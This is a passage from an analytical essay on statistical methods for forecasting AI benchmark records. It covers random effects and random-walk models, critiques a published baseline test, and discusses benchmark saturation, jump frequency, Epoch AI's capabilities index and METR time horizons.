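Here Tₜ is the date of record t, ζ sets the typical length of the gaps, and γ is their rate of growth. They fitted this equation to each category separately. If γ was positive, they simulated future gaps from the equation. Otherwise they drew at random from the category's past gaps, since they didn't believe the gaps would keep shrinking exponentially. They then drew a size for each simulated improvement from the category's power law.

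Forecasting eight weeks ahead, this method had a mean L2 error of 3.17%, against 3.99% for the zero-improvement baseline. This result is more impressive than that of the test of sizes, because the baseline is harder to beat over a fixed period. But the method doesn't use pooling, and they applied it only to categories with at least 15 records. No machine learning benchmark in their data had more than 14, so the method doesn't carry over to benchmarks as it stands.

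The timing model also draws each gap independently of the last, apart from the trend. But Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, found that in all nine fields they studied, the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be. Their data covered 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, including data science competitions, Formula 1 racing and 385 AI tasks from Papers with Code. The number of records after a given number of attempts also varied far more between tasks than it would if records were independent.

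If benchmarks behave like this, simulations with independent gaps will give ranges that are too narrow. Some of the pattern may come from mixing busy or easy tasks with neglected or hard ones. A random effects model of timing, with a separate rate for each benchmark, could capture that part. The evidence from AI is thinner than the total suggests, because the AI tasks averaged only 27 attempts each. Yin and Wang also measured waits in attempts, not weeks.

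### How far do speedruns resemble benchmarks?

Yin and Wang found that the timing of records followed similar patterns in AI and in very different kinds of competition, which supports part of the analogy. But they looked at whether and when each record fell, so their work doesn't test whether improvements shrink in the same way.

Readers of Sevilla's *Analysis of world records in speedrunning* raised two objections. One pointed out that in many games the best time is less than three times as fast as the first, whereas technologies have improved by several orders of magnitude. Another thought that human hands limit speedrunners, because some known techniques are too precise for anyone to perform. This reader suggested studying tool-assisted speedruns, in which software enters the moves, and Sevilla agreed that these would be interesting. The pattern of improvement may also differ, since Berdahl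 and colleagues found that records in many technologies improve more steadily than records in sports and games.

Erdil and Sevilla worry that speedruns might follow a power law because of a "resource overhang", meaning that the effort going into a new game is at first far greater than its difficulty requires. Benchmarks without such an overhang might show a different pattern of diminishing returns. Erdil and Sevilla tried fitting a standard equation from growth economics that can produce this effect, but it matched the speedrun data poorly, so they doubt that an overhang explains the power law.

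The NanoGPT speedrun, a machine learning contest scored in time, allows a more direct comparison. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight specified chips. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, and the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. If improvements had followed Erdil and Sevilla's average curve for video games, 77 records would have made the typical run only about 2.3 times as fast.

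One contest isn't conclusive, but it suggests that coefficients estimated from games are a poor starting point for machine learning, even when both use the same metric. Erdil and Sevilla instead kept the form of the model and estimated new coefficients from benchmark data.

The contest also had something like an overhang, though more of ideas than of effort. METR found that most of the first 20 records imported or adapted existing techniques and only one introduced an invention, whereas a third of later records did. Imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ideas for a 3.0-fold speed-up and invented ideas for a 1.6-fold speed-up. Early progress on other benchmarks may also be fast if researchers begin by applying methods that already work elsewhere.

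Speedrunners usually post videos of their records, so rivals can copy their techniques at once, while many AI developers keep their best methods secret. This difference could affect how quickly records accumulate. Yin and Wang found that contestants in a series of programming competitions set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading solutions as in equally long periods when they couldn't.

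### Pooling the errors instead

An analyst can also let every series keep its own trend and use the whole collection to find out how wrong such trends usually are. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, the gain from a good year is permanent because the next year's change starts from the new level, whereas with a regression line a good year is a temporary departure from the trend. To forecast y τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add τ times the average of its last m yearly changes to its latest value.

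Measured in units of the estimated K², the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks, which would accumulate even if the analyst knew the true drift. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes. The first factor accounts for error in the estimate of K. The table shows the square root of the whole expression, which is the typical error as a multiple of K.

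| Yearly changes used | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

With only three yearly changes, the first factor divides by zero and the expected squared error is infinite. This happens because three changes can be almost identical by chance, which makes the technology look perfectly steady.

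The formula is the same for every technology, so Farmer and Lafond could combine the forecast errors from all 53. They forecast up to 20 years ahead from every possible past date, using five yearly changes each time, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied.

Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that one year of fast progress tends to follow another. Most of the series were too short to measure autocorrelation separately, and for eight technologies the estimate was at one of its extreme values. They therefore used a single value for every technology, chosen to match the observed errors. They thought the true values probably differ, but a shared estimate that is slightly wrong for every technology can forecast better than 53 separate estimates that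 are mostly noise. Their method pools the autocorrelation parameter completely but does not pool the drift or the shocks.

The result may look somewhat better than it should, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole period. A forecaster at the time wouldn't have known which ones to drop.

Applying the method to benchmarks would require a score at regular intervals, such as the best result of each year, and most benchmarks don't last long enough to provide even five yearly changes. A random walk can also move backwards, which a record can't. The formula is still a useful warning against overconfidence. Someone who extrapolates five years ahead from four yearly changes should expect to miss by almost six times the normal yearly fluctuation.

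Extra information about a field doesn't necessarily improve such forecasts. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities of electronic components, such as memory speed. Their forecasts from four measures of the frontier's own history didn't improve when they added 20 measures of the surrounding products and competition between manufacturers. Whether data on competition between AI developers would be more useful is an open question.

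### Hierarchical models of AI benchmarks

Partial pooling models, also called hierarchical or multilevel models, have become common in AI evaluation. Most of the recent ones are tools for measuring current systems, not for forecasting records. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues) presents a general framework for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations, which are often costly and produce variable results. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses partial pooling to stabilise a model's scores on tasks with few questions.

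*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the idea to 29,923 results from nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and take actions). Many combinations of task, model and scaffold have few or no results, and the estimates for these draw on results from the other combinations. This approach could eventually show how much of a new record comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

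Akhtar and colleagues' regression comes closer to a forecast, because it uses properties such as a benchmark's age and size to estimate whether the benchmark is saturated. Given one saturated and one unsaturated benchmark, it ranks the saturated one higher about 98% of the time. But this figure measures how well the regression separates benchmarks whose status is already known. The regression doesn't predict the size or date of the next record.

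One Bayesian analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, does extend a trend into the future. It models AI systems' results on individual tasks together with the time that people need for those tasks. If the length of task that AI can handle grows exponentially, it doubles about every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. But four different trend shapes fit the data about equally well and lead to very different forecasts. The narrow interval therefore applies only if growth is exponential, and pooling results from more tasks doesn't show whether it is.

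## What does the pooled model say about machine learning benchmarks?

After testing their random effects model on speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla fitted it to machine learning benchmarks. They concluded that benchmarks were generally far from saturation, and that sudden large improvements were rare but possible. The study still matters to policy discussions, and Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) cite it in the *International AI Safety Report*. But its data end in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and each conclusion depends on a part of the model that is hard to test with short series.

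### The fitted curve

For benchmarks the equation is

log(L(Rₜ) − L(Rₜ₊₁)) = α + β log t + ε

Here Rₜ is the record error rate at record index t, and L(R) = log(R/(1 − R)) is the log-odds of an error rate R. The difference L(Rₜ) − L(Rₜ₊₁) is the size of the t-th improvement. The other symbols have the same roles as in the speedrun model.

Erdil and Sevilla used the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements. They held back the last improvement on each and fitted the model to the remaining 967, between 2 and 12 per benchmark.

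| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean intercept (α) | −1.545 | −1.672 to −1.418 | The typical first improvement is 0.21 log-odds |
| Mean slope (β) | −0.573 | −0.686 to −0.460 | Doubling the record index shrinks the typical improvement by a third |
| Variance of α between benchmarks | 0.203 | – | Benchmarks typically differ by a factor of 1.6 |
| Variance of β between benchmarks | Set to zero | – | Every benchmark has the same slope |
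| Variance of ε | 1.16 | – | Single improvements typically vary by a factor of 2.9 |

The best-supported result is that improvements shrink as records accumulate. The interval for the slope is well below zero, so returns diminish even in log-odds, at least when measured by record index. They diminish more slowly than in speedrunning, where doubling the record index cuts the typical improvement almost in half.

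The pooled model uses a shared slope for convenience, and the data don't establish that all benchmarks have the same slope. When Erdil and Sevilla let slopes differ between benchmarks, the best estimate of their variance was close to zero, the lowest value a variance can take, and the fitting software became unstable. Setting the variance to exactly zero did not make the forecasts worse, although doing the same for the intercepts did. But with an average of only 3.8 improvements per benchmark, it would have been hard to detect even large differences in slope.

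The fit also reflects the beginning of a series much more than its end. The first and second improvements on each of the 254 benchmarks make up 508 of the 967 improvements, more than half. Some first improvements may be large only because a benchmark's creators published a weak system as the starting point, which would make the slope steeper without reflecting later progress.

### One forecast, worked through

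Suppose a benchmark has had four records and the best system has an error rate of 20%. The invented leaderboard is at exactly this point, with 80% of answers correct after three improvements. The forecast for its fourth improvement takes four steps:

1. The fitted line gives −1.545 − 0.573 × log 4 = −2.339.
2. Undoing the outer logarithm gives a median improvement of e^(−2.339), or 0.096 log-odds.
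3. The log-odds of a 20% error rate are −1.386. Subtracting 0.096 gives −1.483.
4. Converting back gives an error rate of 1/(1 + e^1.483), or 18.5%.

The residuals have a standard deviation of 1.08 on the logarithmic scale, so 95% of fourth improvements should be between 0.012 and 0.80 log-odds. The next record could therefore be an error rate anywhere from 19.8%, an improvement few people would notice, to about 10%, half the current rate. This range reflects only the residual spread. For a benchmark whose history is unknown, differences between benchmarks extend it down to 8.8%.

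The table repeats the calculation for other positions in a series, always starting from an error rate of 20%.

| Improvement number | Median size (log-odds) | Median new error rate | 95% range from residual spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.213 | 16.8% | 19.6% to 4.1% |
| 2 | 0.143 | 17.8% | 19.7% to 7.1% |
| 4 | 0.096 | 18.5% | 19.8% to 10.1% |
| 8 | 0.065 | 19.0% | 19.9% to 12.8% |
| 13 | 0.049 | 19.2% | 19.9% to 14.3% |

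The ranges are lopsided because a few large improvements stretch the upper end. The average improvement is therefore about 1.8 times the median, so adding up median forecasts over many records will underestimate the total progress. The forecast also has no date, because Erdil and Sevilla did not model timing for benchmarks.

### The test on each benchmark's last improvement

To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla used it to predict the 254 improvements they had held back. They also tried exponential decay, in which each improvement is smaller than the last by a constant factor.

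| Forecast | Mean L2 error | Mean L1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-improvement baseline | 24.04% | 16.9% |
| Random effects, exponential decay | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Random effects, power-law decay | 16.93% | 10.61% |

On machine learning benchmarks, the power-law model's L2 error is 30% lower than the baseline's, and its L1 error is 37% lower. On speedruns, after ten records, its L2 error is only 4% lower. This difference is not evidence that the model works better on benchmarks.

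The baseline predicts no improvement, and the test includes only records that did occur, so the baseline had to lose. A forecast beats it whenever the forecast is positive and less than twice the actual improvement. Someone who predicted the same tiny improvement everywhere would have beaten the baseline on all 254 benchmarks without knowing anything about machine learning. The power-law model was therefore bound to win, and the reported significance level of its win, p < 10⁻⁵, is not evidence that it forecasts well.

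A more demanding rival would predict the same sizeable improvement on every benchmark, and the published figures are enough to work out how it would have done. The baseline always predicts zero, so its L1 error is the average of the held-back improvements, 16.9%. If L2 error is the root of the mean squared error, the standard deviation of those improvements is

√(24.04² − 16.9²) = 17.1%

Predicting an improvement of 16.9% every time also gives this L2 error. The error is slightly lower than the exponential model's and barely higher than the power law's, although this constant prediction ignores the record index and the benchmark's history.

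The constant forecast benefits from hindsight, because 16.9% is the average of the improvements it has to predict. Earlier improvements were larger, by roughly half if the fitted curve is right, so a forecaster who relied on them might have predicted about 25% instead. The L2 error would then have been about 19%, and the forecast would still have achieved about 70% of the model's reduction in error relative to the baseline. Most of that reduction therefore comes from predicting any improvement at all, and much less comes from the power law or the pooling.

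However, L2 error may understate the model's accuracy. L2 error is lowest when forecasts are averages, so if the model's forecasts were medians, as the equation suggests, they were systematically too low for this measure. Medians suit L1 error better, and the model may beat a constant more clearly on that measure, but the published figures don't allow the same calculation for L1.

Erdil and Sevilla did not try a moving average on benchmarks because they thought the series were too short to build a good one. That is a fair reason for a benchmark with only two earlier improvements, but they could have tried simpler methods, such as predicting that the next improvement will be as large as the last, which needs only one earlier improvement.

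*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses a wider set of forecasting methods than earlier work. It compares a historical mean with persistence, which repeats the latest observation, and with five methods that model the trajectory. One of these five, simple exponential smoothing, is the kind of moving average that Erdil and Sevilla used on speedruns. Forecasts that accounted for when results were collected did better than the historical mean. The methods predict scores for the next month or year, so a forecast of no change can be right.

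The 2023 test is harder to interpret because Erdil and Sevilla held back only the last improvement on each benchmark, not all improvements after a certain date. If one benchmark's last record came in 2016, the fit could still use 2020 results from other benchmarks, which no forecaster in 2016 would have had. The effect is probably small, because the benchmarks share only a few coefficients. The paper also leaves unclear which benchmarks the results apply to, since its stated cutoff of eight records can't be right.

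### Two decay laws that the data cannot separate

The two decay laws had L2 errors only 2% apart. Erdil and Sevilla first write that the comparison is too noisy to tell which law performs better, and then that the small difference is statistically significant because both models struggle with the same benchmarks. They conclude that their data can't show which law is correct.

The table compares the fitted power law with an illustrative exponential curve that matches it at the first and fifth improvements.

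| Improvement number | Power law (log-odds) | Exponential (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.213 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| 13 | 0.049 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.003 |

The curves differ by at most 20% up to the fifth improvement, a range that contains at least two-thirds of the data. By the thirteenth improvement, they differ by a factor of almost four, but hardly any benchmarks have that many improvements.

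The choice between the exponential law and the power law has little effect on a forecast of the next record on a typical benchmark, but it strongly affects estimates of how far progress can go. The exponential improvements in the table never add up to more than 1.04 log-odds, however long the series continues, so a benchmark that started at 30% error could never get below about 13%, whereas the power law has no such limit.

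### Were benchmarks far from saturation?

Erdil and Sevilla base their first conclusion on what happens when the improvements are added up. If A = e^α is the size of the first improvement, the total after many records is approximately

A × (T^(β+1) − 1)/(β + 1)

where T is the record index. As with speedruns, a slope below −1 implies a floor above zero, because T^(β+1) then shrinks towards zero and the total stays finite. With a slope above −1, the total keeps growing and there is no floor.

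The estimated slope is −0.573, and its whole confidence interval is above −1. Taken literally, this means that benchmarks will eventually reach perfect scores. Erdil and Sevilla don't believe that, because they expect most benchmarks to have some irreducible error. They argue that improvements should shrink much faster as a benchmark gets close to this floor, and the fit shows no sign of that. They therefore infer that the benchmarks were still far from their floors, and expect the pattern to change as they get closer.

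This argument is reasonable, but it assumes the power law. Under exponential decay, the improvements always add up to a finite total, so there is a floor whatever the coefficients are. An analyst who can't tell the two laws apart therefore can't use the power law's slope to show that no floor is near.

The speedruns give another reason for caution. By the same criterion, a fit to the first ten records in each category would have indicated a floor, but a fit to the first fifty did not. Benchmarks have at most 13 improvements, so their slope comes from the same early part of the series that was misleading for speedruns. The speedruns show that a dozen records are too few to judge the limit of an endless series by this criterion, though for benchmarks the error could go in either direction.

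The extrapolation also goes far beyond the data. If error kept falling along the fitted curve in steps of average size, a benchmark would need about 42 improvements to go from 30% error to 1%, more than three times as many as any benchmark in the data had.

Even if the average slope is right, it can't show which benchmarks were close to their ceilings. Suppose a fifth of the 254 were nearly solved and the rest had plenty of room. The model gives all of them the same slope, so the nearly solved ones would only pull the shared estimate down a little. The model also includes only improvements, so a benchmark that stops improving altogether adds nothing more to the fit. Its series ends, even though a complete standstill is the plainest sign of saturation.

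### What the shapes of the curves add

Ott and colleagues also looked at the standstills, and their results seem much less optimistic. Most of their 1,079 record series came from the same source and period as those in the fit. They filled in the days between records with the standing record, rescaled each series so that its scores ran from 0 to 1, and stretched or compressed it to a common length. They then sorted the series into three clusters using a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar curves.

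| Shape | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

Benchmarks in general can be described as far from saturation even though 35% of the series had levelled off, because the two studies measure different things. The shapes depend on calendar time and the slope depends on the record index, so the same benchmark can look saturated by one measure but not by the other.

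The invented leaderboard does this. Its three improvements, fitted on their own, have a slope of −0.58, almost the same as the average benchmark's, so it shows no sign of a floor by Erdil and Sevilla's criterion. Measured by date, though, it made 80% of its total gain in the first 12 months and took another 29 months to make the rest. If it had the fifth record needed to qualify, it would probably join the cluster that rises early and then levels off.

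The shapes don't show that benchmarks were saturated either. Ott and colleagues name three possible reasons for a plateau: a lack of technical progress, a lack of interest from researchers, and a real ceiling. The rescaled curves look the same in all three cases. Some benchmarks also count more than once, since the 1,079 series come from 654 benchmarks, some of which have several metrics. Together, the two studies suggest that results on many benchmarks had stopped improving by 2021, and that those still improving had not slowed dramatically from one record to the next.

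### What happened to the benchmarks after 2021

Later results fit the idea that AI systems in 2021 had a lot of room to improve. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best systems had met or exceeded the human baseline on ImageNet, SuperGLUE (a set of language tasks) and MMLU. On SWE-bench Verified, they rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, which its creators designed to be hard for AI, rose by 30 percentage points in one year.

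These results support the 2023 study less than they appear to. Several of the benchmarks didn't exist in 2021, so the results show that AI had room to improve, but not that there was room left on the 254 benchmarks in the fit, which could have been at their ceilings while the field advanced on harder ones. A direct check would be to extend the same 254 series to July 2025, when Papers with Code closed, and test whether the later improvements followed the curve.

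According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts in 2021 greatly underestimated future scores on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were again too low. A forecaster who took seriously the claim that benchmarks were "far from saturation" might have done better. But the pooled model had no timing component, so it gave no 2023 prediction to compare with the contest forecasts.

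Whether or not the conclusion held in 2021, it no longer describes the benchmarks that developers use for language models. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation on 29 of 60 such benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla predicted that the pattern of improvements would change near the floors, and researchers could now test that with data from these newer benchmarks.

### How often does the model expect a large jump?

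The second conclusion, which comes from the residuals, is that improvements vary widely in size. The residuals have a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so 95% of improvements should fall within a factor of e², or 7.4, of the median. The largest improvements in that range are about 54 times the smallest.

Erdil and Sevilla illustrate this with a benchmark whose first improvement was 1 log-odds. With a rounded slope of −0.5, the median improvement falls to 0.135 log-odds after about 55 improvements. Another improvement of 1 log-odds becomes a two-standard-deviation event, with a chance of about 2%, only at that point. When they checked the actual errors, roughly 2% were off by a factor of 7.4, as they expected.

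They estimate that at most one improvement in fifty is ten times the recent size. The fitted variance gives a similar chance of 1.6%, or about one in sixty, since an improvement that large is 2.1 standard deviations above the line. On the example benchmark with 20% error, it would reduce the error rate to 8.7% instead of 18.5%.

A tenfold surprise once in fifty improvements is rare on a single benchmark, but at that rate the 1,552 improvements in the data would include about 31. If a new model set records on 20 benchmarks and the surprises were independent, it would have a one in three chance of a tenfold surprise on at least one. People who hear about the most striking result from each new model will therefore see jumps much more often than someone who follows one benchmark.

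The surprises are probably not independent. Ott and colleagues noticed a slight clustering of large improvements on language tasks around 2018 and 2019, and suggest that language systems may have improved suddenly while their benchmarks still had room for improvement. They also point out that methods spread between fields, as when researchers applied a type of image-recognition network to text. The pooled model treats every ε as a separate draw, so it cannot represent one invention that raises scores on many benchmarks at once, yet such a jump matters most to the dispute about slow and hard takeoff.

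The estimate of one in fifty could be too high or too low. Unlisted records make jumps look more common than they were, and faulty questions and scores close to chance add to the residual spread. For jumps much larger than tenfold, the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the logarithms follow a bell curve. Under the model, the probability of a hundredfold surprise is about one in 100,000, and 967 improvements are too few to test that figure.

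### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' measure, the number of years by which a result came early, gives a different view because it takes dates into account. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a researcher first judges what the earlier trend was, usually a straight line or an exponential. The past rate is the average progress between the first and last points of that trend.

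AI Impacts' measure subtracts the years that passed, so it can give a completely different result from the pooled model. Suppose a benchmark normally improves by 0.1 log-odds a year, has no new record for ten years, and then improves by 1 log-odds. AI Impacts' measure would show no jump, because ten years of progress took ten years, but under the pooled model the improvement would be ten times as large as expected.

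On a benchmark with frequent records, the pooled model can instead class an improvement as unusual when AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump. If records normally come every four months, an improvement ten times the usual size after the usual wait is 40 months of progress in 4. It arrives three years early, but AI Impacts requires ten years for a moderate jump. If ten ordinary improvements came within a month, the pooled model would not class any of them as unusual, because each has the expected size.

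AI Impacts applied its measure to 38 technological trends, most of which it chose because someone suspected a jump. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them at least a hundred. Many of these departed from trends that were never clear, so researchers also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break with a well-established trend. Only 14 jumps were both robust and larger than a hundred years. They came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable.

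In the trends AI Impacts collected, an average of 1.4% of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps. This is close to the pooled model's one in fifty, but only by coincidence, since a jump of a century's progress is far more extreme than a tenfold improvement on most benchmarks. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because it looked for trends with jumps. The only long AI series in the collection, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, had no jump of more than ten years' progress.

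Both methods apply to AlexNet. In the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet competitions, every team mislabelled at least 25% of the images, and in 2012 AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this improvement equals 3 years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by error rate, 4 by the logarithm of the error rate and 6 by its inverse. The choice of scale can therefore double the estimate, and two earlier competitions are too few to show which scale makes the trend linear.

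AlexNet's step was at least 0.53 in log-odds. If its result counts as the competition's second improvement, the step was 3.7 times the median, and a step this large has about a 10% chance under the pooled model. So by both measures AlexNet was a large but not extraordinary improvement. Its reputation as a turning point comes more from what researchers did with neural networks afterwards, which neither measure captures.

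### Later jumps, and a third clock

A larger jump came on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems released in November 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25% within months of the release. That is an improvement of 2.79 log-odds. If this was the first improvement on the benchmark, it was 13 times the median, and the pooled model gives such an improvement a chance of about 1.4% on a benchmark with no history.

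The model would lead us to expect one such event among many new benchmarks. Somebody picked this case because it was striking, so it can't be used to estimate how common jumps are. The result also depends heavily on the few problems that earlier systems had solved. If the previous best had been 4% instead of 2%, the improvement would have been just under ten times the median.

Other evidence suggests that part of the suddenness comes from gaps between models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares progress with the computing power used for training, instead of with dates or the record index. Averages over many tasks rise fairly smoothly on this scale. In one study it cites, extrapolations to ten times as much computing power predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points.

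Single tasks are less predictable, but very large jumps on them are also rare. The DeepMind authors searched the literature for tasks where performance rose from chance to above 90% in one step, and found only a few. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Both models used at least roughly ten times as much computing power as their predecessors. In such cases a record series shows a single step, no matter how many intermediate models the developer could have trained.

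The choice of metric can also create jumps. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row, with no partial credit. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its score rises from 11% to 60%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work showing that many apparent jumps become smoother with metrics that give partial credit, but it warns against dismissing the jumps for that reason. People usually care whether the whole task gets done, and researchers may only identify the smoother metric after the jump has happened.

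## Can different benchmarks be joined into one longer series?

The pooled model shares information between benchmarks, but each benchmark keeps its own short series of records. When the same systems have scores on several benchmarks, an analyst can put all the results on one scale. If a system scores 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another, the second is harder, and with enough such comparisons the analyst can estimate by how much. A series on the common scale can continue after systems have solved the older benchmarks.

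Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI). They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It reverses the log-odds conversion, so the log-odds of a predicted score equal α(C − D). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

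Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. The software adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope together to minimize the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty on large values. The fit uses no release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The slope shows how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, the coding benchmark, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes such differences to how much the questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard separates models well within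 a narrow range of capability, while one with more varied questions covers a wider range but has more noise, because it has fewer questions at each level.

### Comparing two models that share no benchmark

Suppose three models have these invented scores:

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | – |
| Y | 90% | 20% |
| Z | – | 70% |

X and Z have no benchmark in common, but Y shares one with each of them. We assume that both slopes are 1 and set the old benchmark's difficulty to 0.

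1. On the old benchmark, X's log-odds are 0.41 and Y's are 2.20, so these are their capabilities.
2. On the new benchmark, Y's log-odds are −1.39. The new benchmark's difficulty is therefore 1.39 above Y's capability, or 3.58.
3. Z's log-odds on the new benchmark are 0.85, so Z's capability is 3.58 + 0.85, or 4.43.

Z is about 4 units ahead of X. The equation also predicts the two missing scores, 99% for Z on the old benchmark and 4% for X on the new one.

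This comparison depends entirely on Y. If a badly chosen prompt had cut Y's score on the new benchmark from 20% to 10%, Z's estimated capability would have risen to 5.24 with no change in Z. One shared model is also not enough to estimate the new benchmark's slope. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, Z's estimated capability would be 3.31. A second shared model would help to estimate it. For example, if that model scored 80% on the old benchmark, the new slope would be 1 if it scored 10% on the new one and 1.9 if it scored 5%.

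If the new benchmark shared no models with the others, the analyst could move it and every model tested on it up or down by the same amount without changing any prediction. The software would still produce an answer, but it would come from the penalty on large values, not from the data. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates barely changed, but more models had implausibly high or low capabilities. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence of a model's level.

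The need for overlap also limits how far back the series can go. Ho and colleagues had only about 100 scores from before 2023, covering a handful of models, and left them out of their main analysis.

### The zero and the unit

Only the difference between capability and difficulty enters the equation, so adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions the same. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also changes nothing. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI instead sets the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and that of GPT-5 at 150.

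Ratios between two models' scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's scale, but 46% higher on the original scale (2.65 versus 1.81). Ratios between gaps in scores are meaningful because they don't depend on the choice of zero and unit. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16 on the original scale, is about halfway from GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 on both scales.

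However, new data can change old scores on the joined scale, because the software fits all the models and benchmarks together. A model that set a record of 76% on one benchmark keeps that score, but its score on the joined scale may move a little with each update. If two record-setting models have close scores, the later one could stop being a record.

### Why the newest benchmarks look too hard

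Ho and colleagues place the hardest benchmarks well above the best models on their scale, but they think the fit exaggerates the difficulty of the newest ones. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores are near zero, where the curve is almost flat.

Suppose every model scores about 2%. With a slope of 1, this puts the benchmark's difficulty 3.9 units above the models' capability. If the difficulty were 5.3 units above, the predicted score would be 0.5%, only 1.5 percentage points lower. The two estimates differ by 1.4 units, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The scores therefore rule out a low difficulty but barely distinguish a high one from a very high one. The difficulty becomes much clearer once a few models score 20% or more.

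### How well one number predicts the scores

Ho and colleagues compared the predicted scores with the actual ones using R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The typical error over the whole dataset was about 10 percentage points.

This is good for such a simple equation, but it leaves the order of models with similar ability uncertain. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. In the middle of a curve with a slope of 1, a gap of that size changes the predicted score by about 5 points, half the typical error on a single score. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the error, but many models have only a few scores. The current version of the index, which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, gives a 90% interval for every model's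 score except those of the two anchor models, which Epoch AI fixed.

### Human working time as a common unit

A capability of 2.65 has no obvious meaning outside the benchmarks. METR's time horizon expresses capability in human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the measurement. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-curve to its success rate against the logarithm of human time. If the curve gives 80% for 15-minute tasks and 20% for 4-hour tasks, it crosses 50% at one hour. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human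 times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

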